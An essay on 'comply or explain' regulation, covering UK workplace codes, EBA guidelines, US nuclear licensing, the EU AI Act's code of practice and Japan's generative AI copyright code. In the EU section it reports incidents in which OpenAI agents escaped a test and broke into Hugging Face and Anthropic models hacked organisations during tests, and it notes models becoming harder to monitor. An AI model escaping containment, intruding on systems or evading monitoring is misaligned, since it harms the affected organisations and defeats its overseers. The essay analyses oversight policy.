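British employers have general legal duties to keep people safe at work, and approved codes of practice describe ways to fulfil them. Under section 17 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, failing to observe a code "shall not of itself" make anyone liable to civil or criminal proceedings. But if an employer is prosecuted for breaching a duty that a code covers, and the prosecution proves that the employer did not follow a relevant provision, the court takes the point at issue as proved unless the employer shows that it complied with the duty in some other way.

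Lawyers call this a reversed burden of proof, because a prosecutor normally has to prove every part of an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose a code for bakeries recommends a fixed guard over the blades of a dough mixer. A bakery instead installs a sensor that stops the blades when a hand comes near, and a worker loses a finger. The court thinks there is a 40% chance that the sensor gave the protection the law requires. The bakery loses on this point, because it departed from the code and so has to show that it probably complied with the law. Without the code, it would win, because a 60% chance that it broke the law is well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

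The reason must also be one that the wording of the duty allows. The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, advises in its guidance on proof that "shall" in a statute creates an absolute obligation, so a defendant can't argue that compliance was difficult or even impossible. If the bakery's duty to guard the blades is absolute, it has to show that it guarded them, and explaining that a fixed guard would not fit the machine is no defence.

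Other duties apply only "so far as is reasonably practicable", including the main duties to employees and the public in sections 2 and 3 of the Act. For these, the prosecution needs to prove only that a state of affairs at work created a risk of injury, according to Insurance Day's *Defence of reasonable practicability*. It need not identify specific breaches. Another section of the Act already makes the employer prove that it did everything reasonably practicable, so section 17's reversal of the burden of proof adds less in these cases. The code still helps a court decide what was practicable.

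The judge in this design is powerful, but most employers will never come before it. An employer can depart from a code for twenty years without publishing a reason, and outsiders may learn about the departure only at a trial. In the model above, *q* is low and *s* is high. The law still gives a careful employer an incentive to write down its reasons early, because tests it ran before an accident are more convincing than an argument its lawyers wrote afterwards.

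### Guidelines for bank supervisors in the EU

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, issues guidelines on banking under its founding law, *Regulation (EU) No 1093/2010 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010). The EBA expects both banks and the national authorities that supervise them to make every effort to comply. Article 16(3) places the duty to explain on the national authorities.

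Each authority has two months to respond from the day the EBA publishes a guideline in all the EU's official languages. Under the standard wording, as in the guidelines of the EBA (2019), authorities must notify the agency that they comply or intend to comply, or give their reasons for not complying. They must also report any later change. The EBA treats an authority that does not reply as non-compliant, which closes a gap in the corporate version, where some British companies left out their reasons.

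The EBA has no power under Article 16(3) to reject an authority's reason for not complying. It publishes the fact that the authority does not comply and decides case by case whether to publish the reason too. An authority that gives a poor reason risks embarrassment before other supervisors, who may read more attentively than shareholders but can't overrule the authority either.

The answers appear in a table for each guideline. In the EBA's *Confirmation of compliance with guidelines* on lending, Croatia commented that its consumer credit law has a wider scope than the EU directive, so more loans would count as consumer loans under one part of the guidelines. Anyone can check this specific explanation against Croatian law. In the EBA's table on stress tests of deposit guarantee schemes, which repay savers when a bank fails, Estonia's financial supervisor answered "yes" but listed only three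 points, because the rest of the guidelines were for the country's Guarantee Fund.

A "yes" in these tables can mean that an authority complies or only that it intends to. Ireland's "yes" on the stress tests is dated February 2019, more than two years after Estonia's, so a count taken in 2017 could have given a different result.

The EBA has a stronger procedure for breaches of EU law. Its *Recommendation to the Bulgarian National Bank and Bulgarian Deposit Insurance Fund* (2014), issued under Article 17, set out what the two bodies had to do to comply with the directive on deposit guarantees. A national authority can explain why it does not follow a guideline, but an explanation does not excuse a breach of the directive.

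Banks may have less freedom than their supervisors, who can either comply with an EBA guideline or explain why they don't. Suppose a national authority tells the EBA that it complies with a guideline on lending and then examines banks against it. A bank that uses a different method has to persuade an authority that has publicly committed itself to the guideline, and the bank may find that it can only comply.

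### How often do departures succeed?

The nuclear and workplace designs lead to many individual decisions, but published totals of accepted and refused departures are hard to find. The EBA's tables come closest, but they record whether authorities comply without assessing their reasons.

A high acceptance rate would be hard to interpret anyway. Suppose applicants want to make 50 departures from the Standard Review Plan. After informal talks with the staff, they drop 40, and the NRC accepts nine of the remaining ten. The acceptance rate is 90%, but applicants get only 18% of the departures they wanted. The reverse can happen in court. If prosecutors bring only the cases where the alternative was clearly unsafe, employers will nearly always lose, even if most departures from the codes are harmless.

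Individual cases show that an unusual design can at least pass review. NuScale asked the NRC to certify a small reactor, the first of its kind, that uses gravity and natural circulation to cool its core. Criteria written for reactors with powerful pumps would fit such a design badly, and the NRC acknowledges that some criteria in its plan don't readily apply to reactors with simplified or passive safety systems. The NRC staff finished their safety review in August 2020, within the 42 months they had planned.

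### Delay and the need for expertise

Three and a half years is a long wait, even if planned. In Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, President Trump complained that the government had authorised 133 reactors for construction between 1954 and 1978, but that only two new reactors had entered commercial operation since. The order set an 18-month limit for decisions on licences to build and operate new reactors, as Power Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) describes. This limit is not directly comparable with NuScale's 42 months, because NuScale was seeking certification of a design.

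The duty to explain departures accounts for at most part of this. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025), a report by an advocacy group, also lists the applicant's readiness and whether opponents contest the licence at a hearing as factors. It traces many of the longest steps to the Commission's procedural choices, such as the format of hearings and the scope of an advisory committee's review. A company that followed the Standard Review Plan exactly would still face most of these.

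Whoever judges an explanation also has to understand it. Shareholders can judge whether a founder should hold two jobs without special training, but judging a new way of cooling a reactor takes experienced engineers, and the NRC is losing them. In May 2026 Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the people leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The White House budget plan would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts.

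In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that gives its staff more comparisons to judge. The rule lets companies reuse data from government demonstration reactors, but an applicant must identify where its commercial plant differs from the demonstration reactor in design, site or hazards, as ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports. The NRC says its reviews will remain independent, but its staff will still need to know which differences matter.

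The burden of proof determines what happens when the judge can't tell a good explanation from a bad one. In the model above, firm A had a safe alternative and firm B had only an excuse. If firms must prove their case, both lose, so the rule works as a mandate. If the judge must prove that an explanation is bad, both win, and the rule works like disclosure with extra paperwork. Putting the burden on firms is therefore the cautious choice where wrongly accepting an explanation could kill people, but it also means that a judge who lacks the knowledge to assess explanations will reject good alternatives. The burden also encourages firms to produce evidence, which is useful because they usually know far more about their designs than a regulator does.

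### When guidance turns into a rule

An agency may call its guidance optional and still expect everyone to follow it. The NRC's Standard Review Plan has been an example from the start. A 1975 NRC office letter called the plan "the most definitive basis available" for the agency's view of an acceptable level of safety for light-water reactors. Few applicants would read that and think the plan was just one option among many.

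In the United States this is also a legal problem. To issue a binding regulation, an agency normally has to publish a proposal and take public comments, while it can issue guidance much more easily. If it enforces the guidance rigidly, it has made a rule without following the procedure. Parrillo, who interviewed 135 people for a government advisory body, reports in *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* that critics accuse agencies of doing exactly this and so pressing companies to follow guidance just as rigidly. A company that needs an agency's approval has a strong reason to follow the guidance, because arguing about whether it is really optional takes time and loses goodwill.

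Interviews can't measure how often guidance becomes rigid, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk. Still, reviewers have incentives to apply guidance rigidly. A reviewer who accepts an unusual pump will have to answer for the decision if it fails, but nobody will find out if the reviewer refuses one that would have worked. Checking a design against a familiar criterion is also quicker than working out from first principles whether an alternative is safe.

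A reasonable argument for some rigidity is that the outcome of an application should not depend on which engineer reads it. The main purpose of the Standard Review Plan is to make staff reviews uniform for this reason. *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, argues that courts should distinguish between guidance that binds an agency's own staff and guidance that binds the companies it regulates. An agency could, for example, order its reviewers to consider every alternative in the same way. The distinction is harder to maintain if the agency orders them to accept only what the manual describes, because applicants then have to follow the manual too.

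According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, American courts often ask whether an agency has created a binding norm for the public or for itself. Some judges focus on a document's formal legal consequences and others on its practical effects. An agency that actually accepts good alternatives, and can point to examples, has a better answer for judges who focus on practical effects.

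Written decisions provide those examples. The Swedish worry about teaching companies safe wording applies to these decisions too, though perhaps less in engineering. A copied explanation is boilerplate only when the circumstances behind it are different. If the NRC has just approved one plant, its staff can spend less time on an identical design under the same conditions, because the facts as well as the wording are the same.

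### Approval in all but name

If a firm may legally depart from a benchmark but cannot act until somebody accepts its reasons, it needs approval, whatever the rule is called. American nuclear licensing is explicitly an approval system for the plant as a whole, and in practice it is one for each departure too, because the company cannot operate until the NRC is satisfied. By contrast, the British bakery can install its sensor tomorrow and accept the risk of losing in court. A national bank supervisor can ignore an EBA guideline from the first day if it is willing to appear in the table as non-compliant.

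A slow decision can make a right to explain worthless. In the model, if a regulator took a month to accept firm A's alternative, A would lose its contract just as if it had complied. A would then have no reason to prepare an explanation, and the regulator would never see its equally safe alternative.

A regulator without licensing power can still end up controlling whether firms go ahead. If the penalty for misjudging what the regulator will accept is large enough, firms will ask for reassurance before they act, and an official's informal approval becomes a condition of going ahead. This is worse than a formal licence in one respect, since an applicant who is refused a licence usually gets written grounds and a right of appeal, while a firm discouraged over the phone gets neither. Whether the European Commission's assessments of AI developers under the EU's code have this effect will depend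 largely on whether a developer can release a model before the Commission has decided.

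## What must developers explain under the EU's AI code of practice?

A developer can release an AI model in the EU before the European Commission has judged the developer's reasons for departing from the code of practice. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has no licensing step for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can even evaluate a model before release, but nothing in the Act makes the developer wait for the result. The system could still move towards prior approval in practice, because the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, encourages them to cooperate with it informally while they train a model.

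### A binding law and an optional code

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations falls into this group. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests that try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and cyberattack. These duties bind every developer that puts such a model on the EU market.

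Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or who should do it. The code of practice gives one set of answers. Independent experts drafted the voluntary code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, according to the Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all general-purpose models, while the third, on safety and security, is for the few developers whose models carry systemic risk. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that the code is adequate for demonstrating compliance.

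A developer may use an adequate code to show that it meets Article 55. A developer that doesn't rely on one must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission then assesses. This arrangement has all five parts of a "comply or explain" rule, though the Act never uses the phrase. The code is the benchmark, and a developer's signature is its statement of compliance. A developer that does not sign must give an explanation to the AI Office, which can ask further questions and propose penalties if the answer is poor.

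A developer that uses an alternative to the code must show that the alternative satisfies the law, as in American nuclear licensing. This is a stricter requirement than in British corporate governance. A developer may decline to sign simply because it dislikes the code, but it must still evaluate its model.

Signing the code does not settle whether a developer complies with the law. The European Commission (2025) describes signing as a "straightforward way of demonstrating compliance" in guidelines issued alongside the code, and will focus on checking that signatories do what they promised. The code is a temporary measure until European standards bodies have written harmonised technical standards. Developers that follow those standards will benefit from a legal presumption that they comply, which the code does not offer.

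Article 56 allowed the Commission to impose common rules if the experts' code was late or inadequate, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes. Developers that took part in the drafting therefore knew, as British boards did in 1992, that binding rules might follow if the voluntary code failed.

### What a developer outside the code has to explain

In paragraph 95 of its guidelines, the Commission says it expects a developer that does not follow the code to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance with the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the developer's measures with those in the code.

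The table shows three entries from an invented gap analysis.

| The code asks for | The developer does this instead | Its explanation must show |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outsiders | A separate team inside the company tests the model | That the team has the skill and freedom to report bad results |
| Specified protections against theft of the model | It keeps the model on computers with no internet connection | That neither a thief nor the model itself could get the files out |
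| Criteria, set in advance, for when a risk is acceptable | A committee judges each model separately | That the committee would refuse a model that was too dangerous |

An engineer could check the second entry by inspecting the computers. The third is much harder, because a committee that has approved every model so far might have applied strict standards to safe models, or might have no standards at all. The AI Office would have to ask for the committee's minutes, or for an example of a model that it delayed.

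Paragraph 95 sets no deadline or format for a gap analysis, and no criteria for a good one. The guidelines are not legally binding, so a developer can omit the gap analysis without breaking the law, as long as it demonstrates compliance another way. A complete gap analysis would give the AI Office more information than a British company's statement does, because it covers both the measures the developer follows and those it doesn't.

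The Commission warns that developers outside the code may receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. This is fair, since a regulator that receives reports in twenty different formats needs more time to understand each one. But the extra requests also increase the burden of explaining, *e* in the model above, and some developers may sign just to avoid the work.

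Signing may also reduce a fine, because the guidelines allow the Commission to treat commitments under the code as a mitigating factor when it sets the amount. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that breaches the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission cannot fine a developer simply for declining to sign the code.

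The guidelines allow some temporary departures. Developers that were training models in August 2025 and expected difficulty complying were supposed to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They need not retrain those models if, for instance, some information about the training data no longer exists, but they must disclose and justify the gap, both in their copyright policy and in the public summary of the training data.

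### What signatories have to explain

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the code's chapter on severe risks, contains several exceptions that signatories may use only if they can justify doing so.

Developers that go without outside testing must justify the decision in their model report, the document on a model's risks that each signatory sends to the AI Office. Appendix 3.5 of the code requires independent external evaluators to assess a model for systemic risk, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the two exceptions. A developer may go without these evaluators if the model is comparably safe to one that has already been through the process, or if the developer could not find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. In the second case, it must take the added uncertainty into account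 when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

Appendix 3.5 is close to a mandate with two exemptions, and it leaves developers less freedom than a British board has. A developer cannot justify skipping outside testing by saying that it would delay the launch or that the developer's own staff are better, because neither reason is on the list.

The exemption for developers that search for a suitable external evaluator and fail to find one will probably cause the most argument. The Commission's guidelines accept that the supply of external evaluators is still developing and that their methods may be inconsistent at first, so a developer could truthfully report that nobody suitable was available. But the developer decides how early to start looking, how much to pay and how much access to offer. If it offers three days with a restricted version of the model, good evaluators may refuse, and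 the developer can then report that its search failed. To judge such an explanation, the AI Office needs to see the terms the developer offered as well as the refusals.

The other exemption rests on the code's concept of a "similarly safe or safer" model. Suppose a developer has fully assessed a large model and now wants to release a smaller, cheaper version. It may treat the new model as similarly safe for a particular risk if three conditions hold:

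- It can foresee no materially different way in which the new model could cause that harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences.
- It knows of no difference between the two models, for example in their safeguards, that would be likely to raise the risk.

The exemption is sensible for a smaller version of the same model, because a full assessment would repeat work for little benefit. It is riskier when two models have similar capabilities but behave differently. For example, both might get the same score on a test of hacking ability even though the new one is more likely to break out of its test environment. The third condition covers only the differences the developer knows about. An outside evaluator might find others, but the exemption means the developer doesn't need one.

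The provisions on security come closest to the British mechanism. The chapter lists protections for a model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model and that a thief would want to copy. A signatory may use other protections, for example because its computer systems work differently, but they must achieve the same objective and it must justify them in its model report. These rules allow a firm to use an equally safe substitute, like firm A in the model above, but not to depart from the list only to save money.

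Developers also have some choice of methods. A signatory should normally adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The code also recognises that a developer may find a more efficient method that is at least as safe, and recommends considering such methods for wider use. Flexibility is supposed to allow this kind of learning, but it works only if somebody passes the good alternatives on to the people who revise the code.

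Even a developer that uses none of these exceptions has to explain its decision to release. The model report must give detailed reasons why the remaining risks are acceptable, including the safety margin the developer allowed. It must also describe how the developer made the decision, including whether outside evaluators influenced it, and the conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold. British companies do not have to state in advance what would prove their explanations wrong. If a developer writes that the risks are acceptable because its model cannot carry out a long cyberattack without human help, the AI Office knows what evidence should reopen the question.

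These reports could still fill up with boilerplate. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published a template safety framework that anybody may copy. It is based on the code and includes a ready-made section on similarly safe models. The template saves smaller developers a lot of work, but the AI Office will have to look for the facts that a company added to the standard text.

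### Who sees the explanations

Developers send most of these explanations to the AI Office rather than publishing them. According to the Commission's page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, they must submit documents through EU SEND, a confidential online system. These include safety frameworks, model reports, serious incident reports, and compliance reports from developers that have not signed the code.

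| Information | What the AI Office receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a developer has signed | The signed form | A list of signatories |
| Safety framework | The full document | A summary, if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model report, with reasons for any missing outside evaluation | The full document, normally by the release date | A summary on the same condition, or nothing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" |
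| Gap analysis by a non-signatory | The report, if the developer writes one | Nothing required |
| Answers to formal requests | The full answers | Nothing required |

The published summary of a model report must describe the risk assessment's results and the safeguards in general terms, but the developer may remove trade secrets and details that would weaken its security. The summary could leave out why no outsider tested the model. Many developers voluntarily publish more than the required summary, so readers may still learn the reason.

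The claim that a model is "similarly safe or safer" is unusually valuable to developers because it can exempt them from both outside testing and publishing a summary. If the claim is wrong, only the AI Office could notice.

Because explanations are not published, a developer can describe its security in detail to the AI Office without helping attackers or competitors. The Commission has promised to protect confidential business information. But secrecy also prevents researchers, customers and rival developers from comparing explanations or pointing out weak ones. The European Banking Authority's public tables allow more comparison.

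The AI Office can question the developer and judge its answer, and the Commission can impose a penalty, so the arrangement fits Bovens's definition of accountability better than a published safety framework does. But the office may not have enough staff to use those powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect.

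### Meta refuses and xAI signs one chapter

As of September 2026, the Commission listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Neither Meta nor any Chinese developer was among them.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the code. He argued that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. These objections to the code explain why Meta refused to sign, but not how Meta tests its models or protects them from theft, which Article 55 requires it to demonstrate.

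Kaplan's complaint has some substance. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists in November 2026 that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. Article 55 requires evaluations and adversarial testing but does not say that outsiders must do them. That requirement comes from the code, as do the two exceptions. If the Commission treats the code's version as the law, a developer that hasn't signed the code has little choice but to follow it, as applicants found with American agencies' guidance. A gap analysis would be the natural place for Meta to argue that a particular measure exceeds the Act.

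Meta has released its newer models under the name Muse, and in October 2026 it presented Muse Wonder as a match for ChatGPT and Claude. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, wrote that Meta's choice whether to publish the model's parameters would decide how it files in Europe. That choice should matter little if the model carries systemic risk. The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but the exemption doesn't cover frontier models, as Constantin (2026) had pointed out a month earlier in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. If Meta offers such a model in the EU, it must explain to the AI Office how it meets Article 55, whether or not the model is open.

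Meta has since signed a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, as *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) announced. So Meta does not object to all such codes, but signing this one does not affect its duties under Article 55.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter but rejected the other two, complaining that parts of the code would harm innovation and that its copyright rules went too far. The Commission states next to its list of signatories that xAI must therefore demonstrate compliance with the Act's transparency and copyright rules in other ways. xAI must provide the same model reports on severe risks as any other signatory.

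The public list shows which chapters a company has rejected, but companies need not publish the documents that contain the reasons that matter legally. As of early December 2026, neither Meta nor xAI appears to have published a gap analysis, and the Commission has not announced whether it accepts either company's alternative means, so the most direct test of paragraph 95 may already have taken place in private.

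### The first requests for information

The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties of developers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026, a year after those duties began to apply. It can request information, evaluate models, demand safeguards, have a model withdrawn from the market and impose fines.

In one set of its first requests for information, the AI Office asked developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. In the other set, it asked about copyright and training data. The lawyer Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory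 Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on them on 26 August.

Estimates of how many companies received the questions vary. Virkkunen spoke in October of about ten companies for the safety questions and about twenty for copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Euractiv and Mondaq give more than 30 for copyright alone. The German news agency dpa, in Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026), gives more than 30 for both sets combined, which fits Virkkunen's numbers better.

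The Commission used formal copyright requests to get explanations from developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Safety requests also went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both signed the code, and to several Chinese companies. Signing therefore did not exempt developers from requests, although Virkkunen said that some companies received none because the AI Office had already been in close dialogue with them. Paragraph 95 warns that developers outside the code may get more requests, but it is too early to say whether they do, because the Commission has not published a list of recipients.

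A company that ignores a request risks a second request and then a fine, according to Euractiv. Mondaq adds that an incorrect or misleading answer can also bring a fine. The threat of a fine gives developers a reason to answer truthfully only if someone can detect a false answer. Every company had replied to the first round of requests by November, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Along with its questions, the AI Office sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work, so later explanations may have to meet a more detailed standard than the code's.

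On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about a series of incidents. In July, more than 700 OpenAI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models had hacked three organisations during tests. The office asked how many incidents had occurred, which affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

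Officials said in CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems* that both companies had told the Commission about their first incidents before the public heard of them. But Virkkunen admitted in November that the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that developers sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. This lack of knowledge is a more basic problem than a vague explanation. A British board always knows whether its chair is also its chief executive, but a developer may believe it follows the code's provisions on containing a model until an outsider reports a break-in.

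The companies may also have a legal objection. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, not those still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during tests but apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Article 55 partly supports the Commission, because it covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The lawyers can answer that the duty still falls on companies that supply a model in the EU, and that an unreleased model may never be supplied there. If they are right, developers do not have to explain some of the most serious incidents so far to the Commission.

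Punto Informatico and others described the requests in October as an investigation. That seems premature, since Virkkunen said in November that requests for information always come first and that investigations were still possible. By early December 2026 the Commission had not publicly found any developer in breach of Article 55, and it was not known to have fined a developer or ordered a model withdrawn.

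Some campaigners want the Commission to move faster. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups and several researchers urge the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also object that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to verify details such as evaluation results and how much computing power a developer used. The false claims of compliance that Rose found in Denmark support their concern.

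Published decisions would help developers as well as critics. American nuclear applicants can read why the regulator accepted an earlier design, but an AI developer considering an alternative to the code has no example of what the Commission counts as "adequate". Without one, the developer's safest course is to follow the code, even when its own method is better.

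## What have AI developers explained under Japan's code?

In Japan's system, AI developers publish their reasons but no regulator judges them, which is nearly the reverse of the EU's arrangement. On 25 August 2026 the government adopted the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*, which explicitly applies "comply or explain" to companies offering generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, programs or other content.

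Japan's code covers copyright and transparency, not severe risks. It has no provisions on testing models for dangerous abilities, and it mentions safety mainly as a reason for withholding information. It is useful here because Google and four other companies have already filed statements under it, so outsiders can compare what developers say when they depart from the same provision.

### From a voluntary guideline to a code

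The code came out of a government panel on intellectual property and AI, which first met in October 2023. The panel resumed in October 2025 after an 18-month break, according to Akinai's (2026) report on the first filings, *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社*. Members had already discussed using voluntary guidelines to increase transparency, according to the minutes of the panel's December 2025 meeting. The Cabinet Office consulted the public on a draft from 26 December to 26 January, and the panel broadly approved a revised version on 18 August, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data*.

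In its December draft, the Cabinet Office cited two models for the code, the EU's AI Act and the stewardship codes that investors follow. The purpose clause in the final version mentions only the stewardship codes.

The final code applies to companies that offer generative AI systems they have built to the public or put such systems into their own public products. It also covers foreign companies whose services people in Japan can use. It excludes people who only do research, most contractors who do part of the work, and firms that train a system only on their own data for internal use. A company that adapts a general model for the construction industry, for example, is responsible only for its own changes, on the assumption that the original developer will answer for the rest.

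### The three principles

To comply with the code, a company keeps a standing disclosure on its website (Principle 1) and answers individual questions about its training data (Principles 2 and 3).

| Principle | Who can ask | What the company should disclose | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody needs to ask | An outline of its models, training data, crawlers, lines of responsibility and copyright safeguards | None |
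| 2 | Someone engaged in or preparing legal proceedings over their rights, or their lawyer | Whether the training data include a given web address | The person must state a purpose and promise not to use the answer for anything else |
| 3 | A user whose AI-generated content resembles something online | The same | The user must supply the content and the prompt, and promise not to use the answer in legal proceedings |

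Suppose an illustrator finds that an image generator produces pictures very similar to those on her website. Under Principle 1, she can look up the names of the developer's crawlers (programs that automatically collect web pages) and whether they follow instructions not to access a site. If she is preparing to sue, under Principle 2 she can send the developer her page's address and ask whether the training data included her site.

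The answer would cover the site but not any particular drawing, because the code does not extend the question to individual works. The developer also has to report only what it can easily look up. It may charge a fee or cap requests to prevent abuse, but not to discourage people from asking. It has no fixed deadline for answering.

Unlike the British listing rule, Principles 2 and 3 give outsiders a limited right to question the company, which Bovens counts as one element of accountability. A company can still decline to take part by giving a reason.

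### Who checks the explanations

A company first decides whether to accept the code. If it does, it publishes a declaration, describes what it does under each principle and gives its reasons for any it does not follow. It then sends a form to the Cabinet Office, which adds the company to a public list with a link to the company's page. The company should review its declaration, descriptions and reasons once a year.

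According to the Cabinet Office's filing form, officials confirm only that the company is in business and that the page exists. They do not compare the page with the code, and they will not answer outsiders' queries about it. A company could therefore declare full compliance and stay on the list without following any of the code.

False or empty claims of compliance are a realistic worry. HRGL (2023), a consultancy, found that 87% of the large Japanese companies it examined said they followed a corporate governance provision on disclosing investment in intellectual property, but only 56% disclosed anything specific.

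The list also shows only the companies that filed, so a developer that ignores the Japanese code does not appear on it. The European Banking Authority, by contrast, lists bank supervisors as non-compliant if they do not respond. The Japanese code nominally covers the absent developer, but its request for explanations applies only to companies that accept the code.

The lawyer Watanabe, who analysed the August draft for company legal departments, still warns them not to ignore it. The code has no penalties, but the list lets markets and business partners see how a company has responded. A publisher choosing between two AI suppliers could ask why one of them is missing from the list. Akinai reports that Japan's Digital Agency is considering whether to add the code's contents to its guidelines on public bodies' use of generative AI. If it does, a supplier that gives a poor explanation could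 lose government work.

### What counts as a reason

The code says more about acceptable reasons than the British listing rule does.

- A company that has no system for answering questions under Principles 2 and 3 cannot just say so. It should also say when it expects to have one, taking its size into account.
- A company that shows, with the necessary grounds, that disclosure is technically impossible has given a valid explanation.
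- Pointing to a restriction in a contract or in terms of service is not enough. The company should explain why it has the restriction.

The first of these rules is the most useful because it lets readers tell a company that needs more time from one that does not intend to comply. It also gives them a date to hold the company to. But officials do not check whether the filings follow the code, so a company that leaves out the date faces no formal consequence.

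Companies do not have to disclose sensitive information, which includes trade secrets and anything related to safety or security. The exemption makes sense for details that would help a thief or an attacker, but it is also the easiest reason to overuse, because outsiders cannot tell whether a secret is worth protecting. Under Principles 2 and 3, a company should therefore engage in "sincere consideration and consultation" before refusing to disclose a trade secret.

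The government's model answers set a low standard. The code refers companies to the Cabinet Office's *Summary of disclosure items Specific examples* for the right level of detail. It includes a sample explanation from a developer that licensed a model from another firm. The developer says it cannot name the firm because of a confidentiality clause and because the matter is at the core of its business. Any company with a similar contract could copy this explanation, and it does not give the parties' reason for agreeing to confidentiality, which the code calls for. In the sample disclosure on training data, the entry on whether the company collects web pages is one word, "Conducted".

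The code also asks people not to immediately criticise a company solely because it has not disclosed an item under Principle 1. This request has some justification, because if every gap brings public anger, companies have a reason to stay off the list or write something vague in every box. However, public criticism is almost the only sanction available, and the government is asking people to hold it back. The request is at least narrow, since it does not protect a company that gives a bad reason or apply to refusals under Principles 2 and 3.

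### Complaints from both sides

The Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business group, objected in its comments on the draft that the legal basis was unclear and that companies could not tell what an adequate explanation would contain. It asked for collections of good examples of both compliance and explanation. It also wanted listed companies to be able to use their existing reports instead of a new format, because it thought this would make the information easier to find and compare.

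Eleven Japanese companies, led by the AI firm ABEJA, raised the more basic objection that the code was out of line with the EU's AI Act and with the Hiroshima process, an international framework for AI developers' disclosures. Their representative, the ABEJA lawyer Furukawa (2026), argued in April that Principle 1 differed from the EU's rules in its purpose, its audience and the information it covered, and that the EU had no counterpart to Principles 2 and 3.

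Individual questions can be useful even though they have no European counterpart. Before deciding whether to sue, the illustrator may need to know whether a developer collected pages from her website, and she cannot learn that from a general summary of training data. Still, a Japanese developer could reasonably dislike having to prepare a different disclosure for each market.

The Cabinet Office made some concessions in a revised draft of the code. On 20 August the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, welcomed the draft, which stated plainly that the code was not binding and would not force companies to reveal sensitive information. The alliance also noted that the office had greatly narrowed the range of companies covered.

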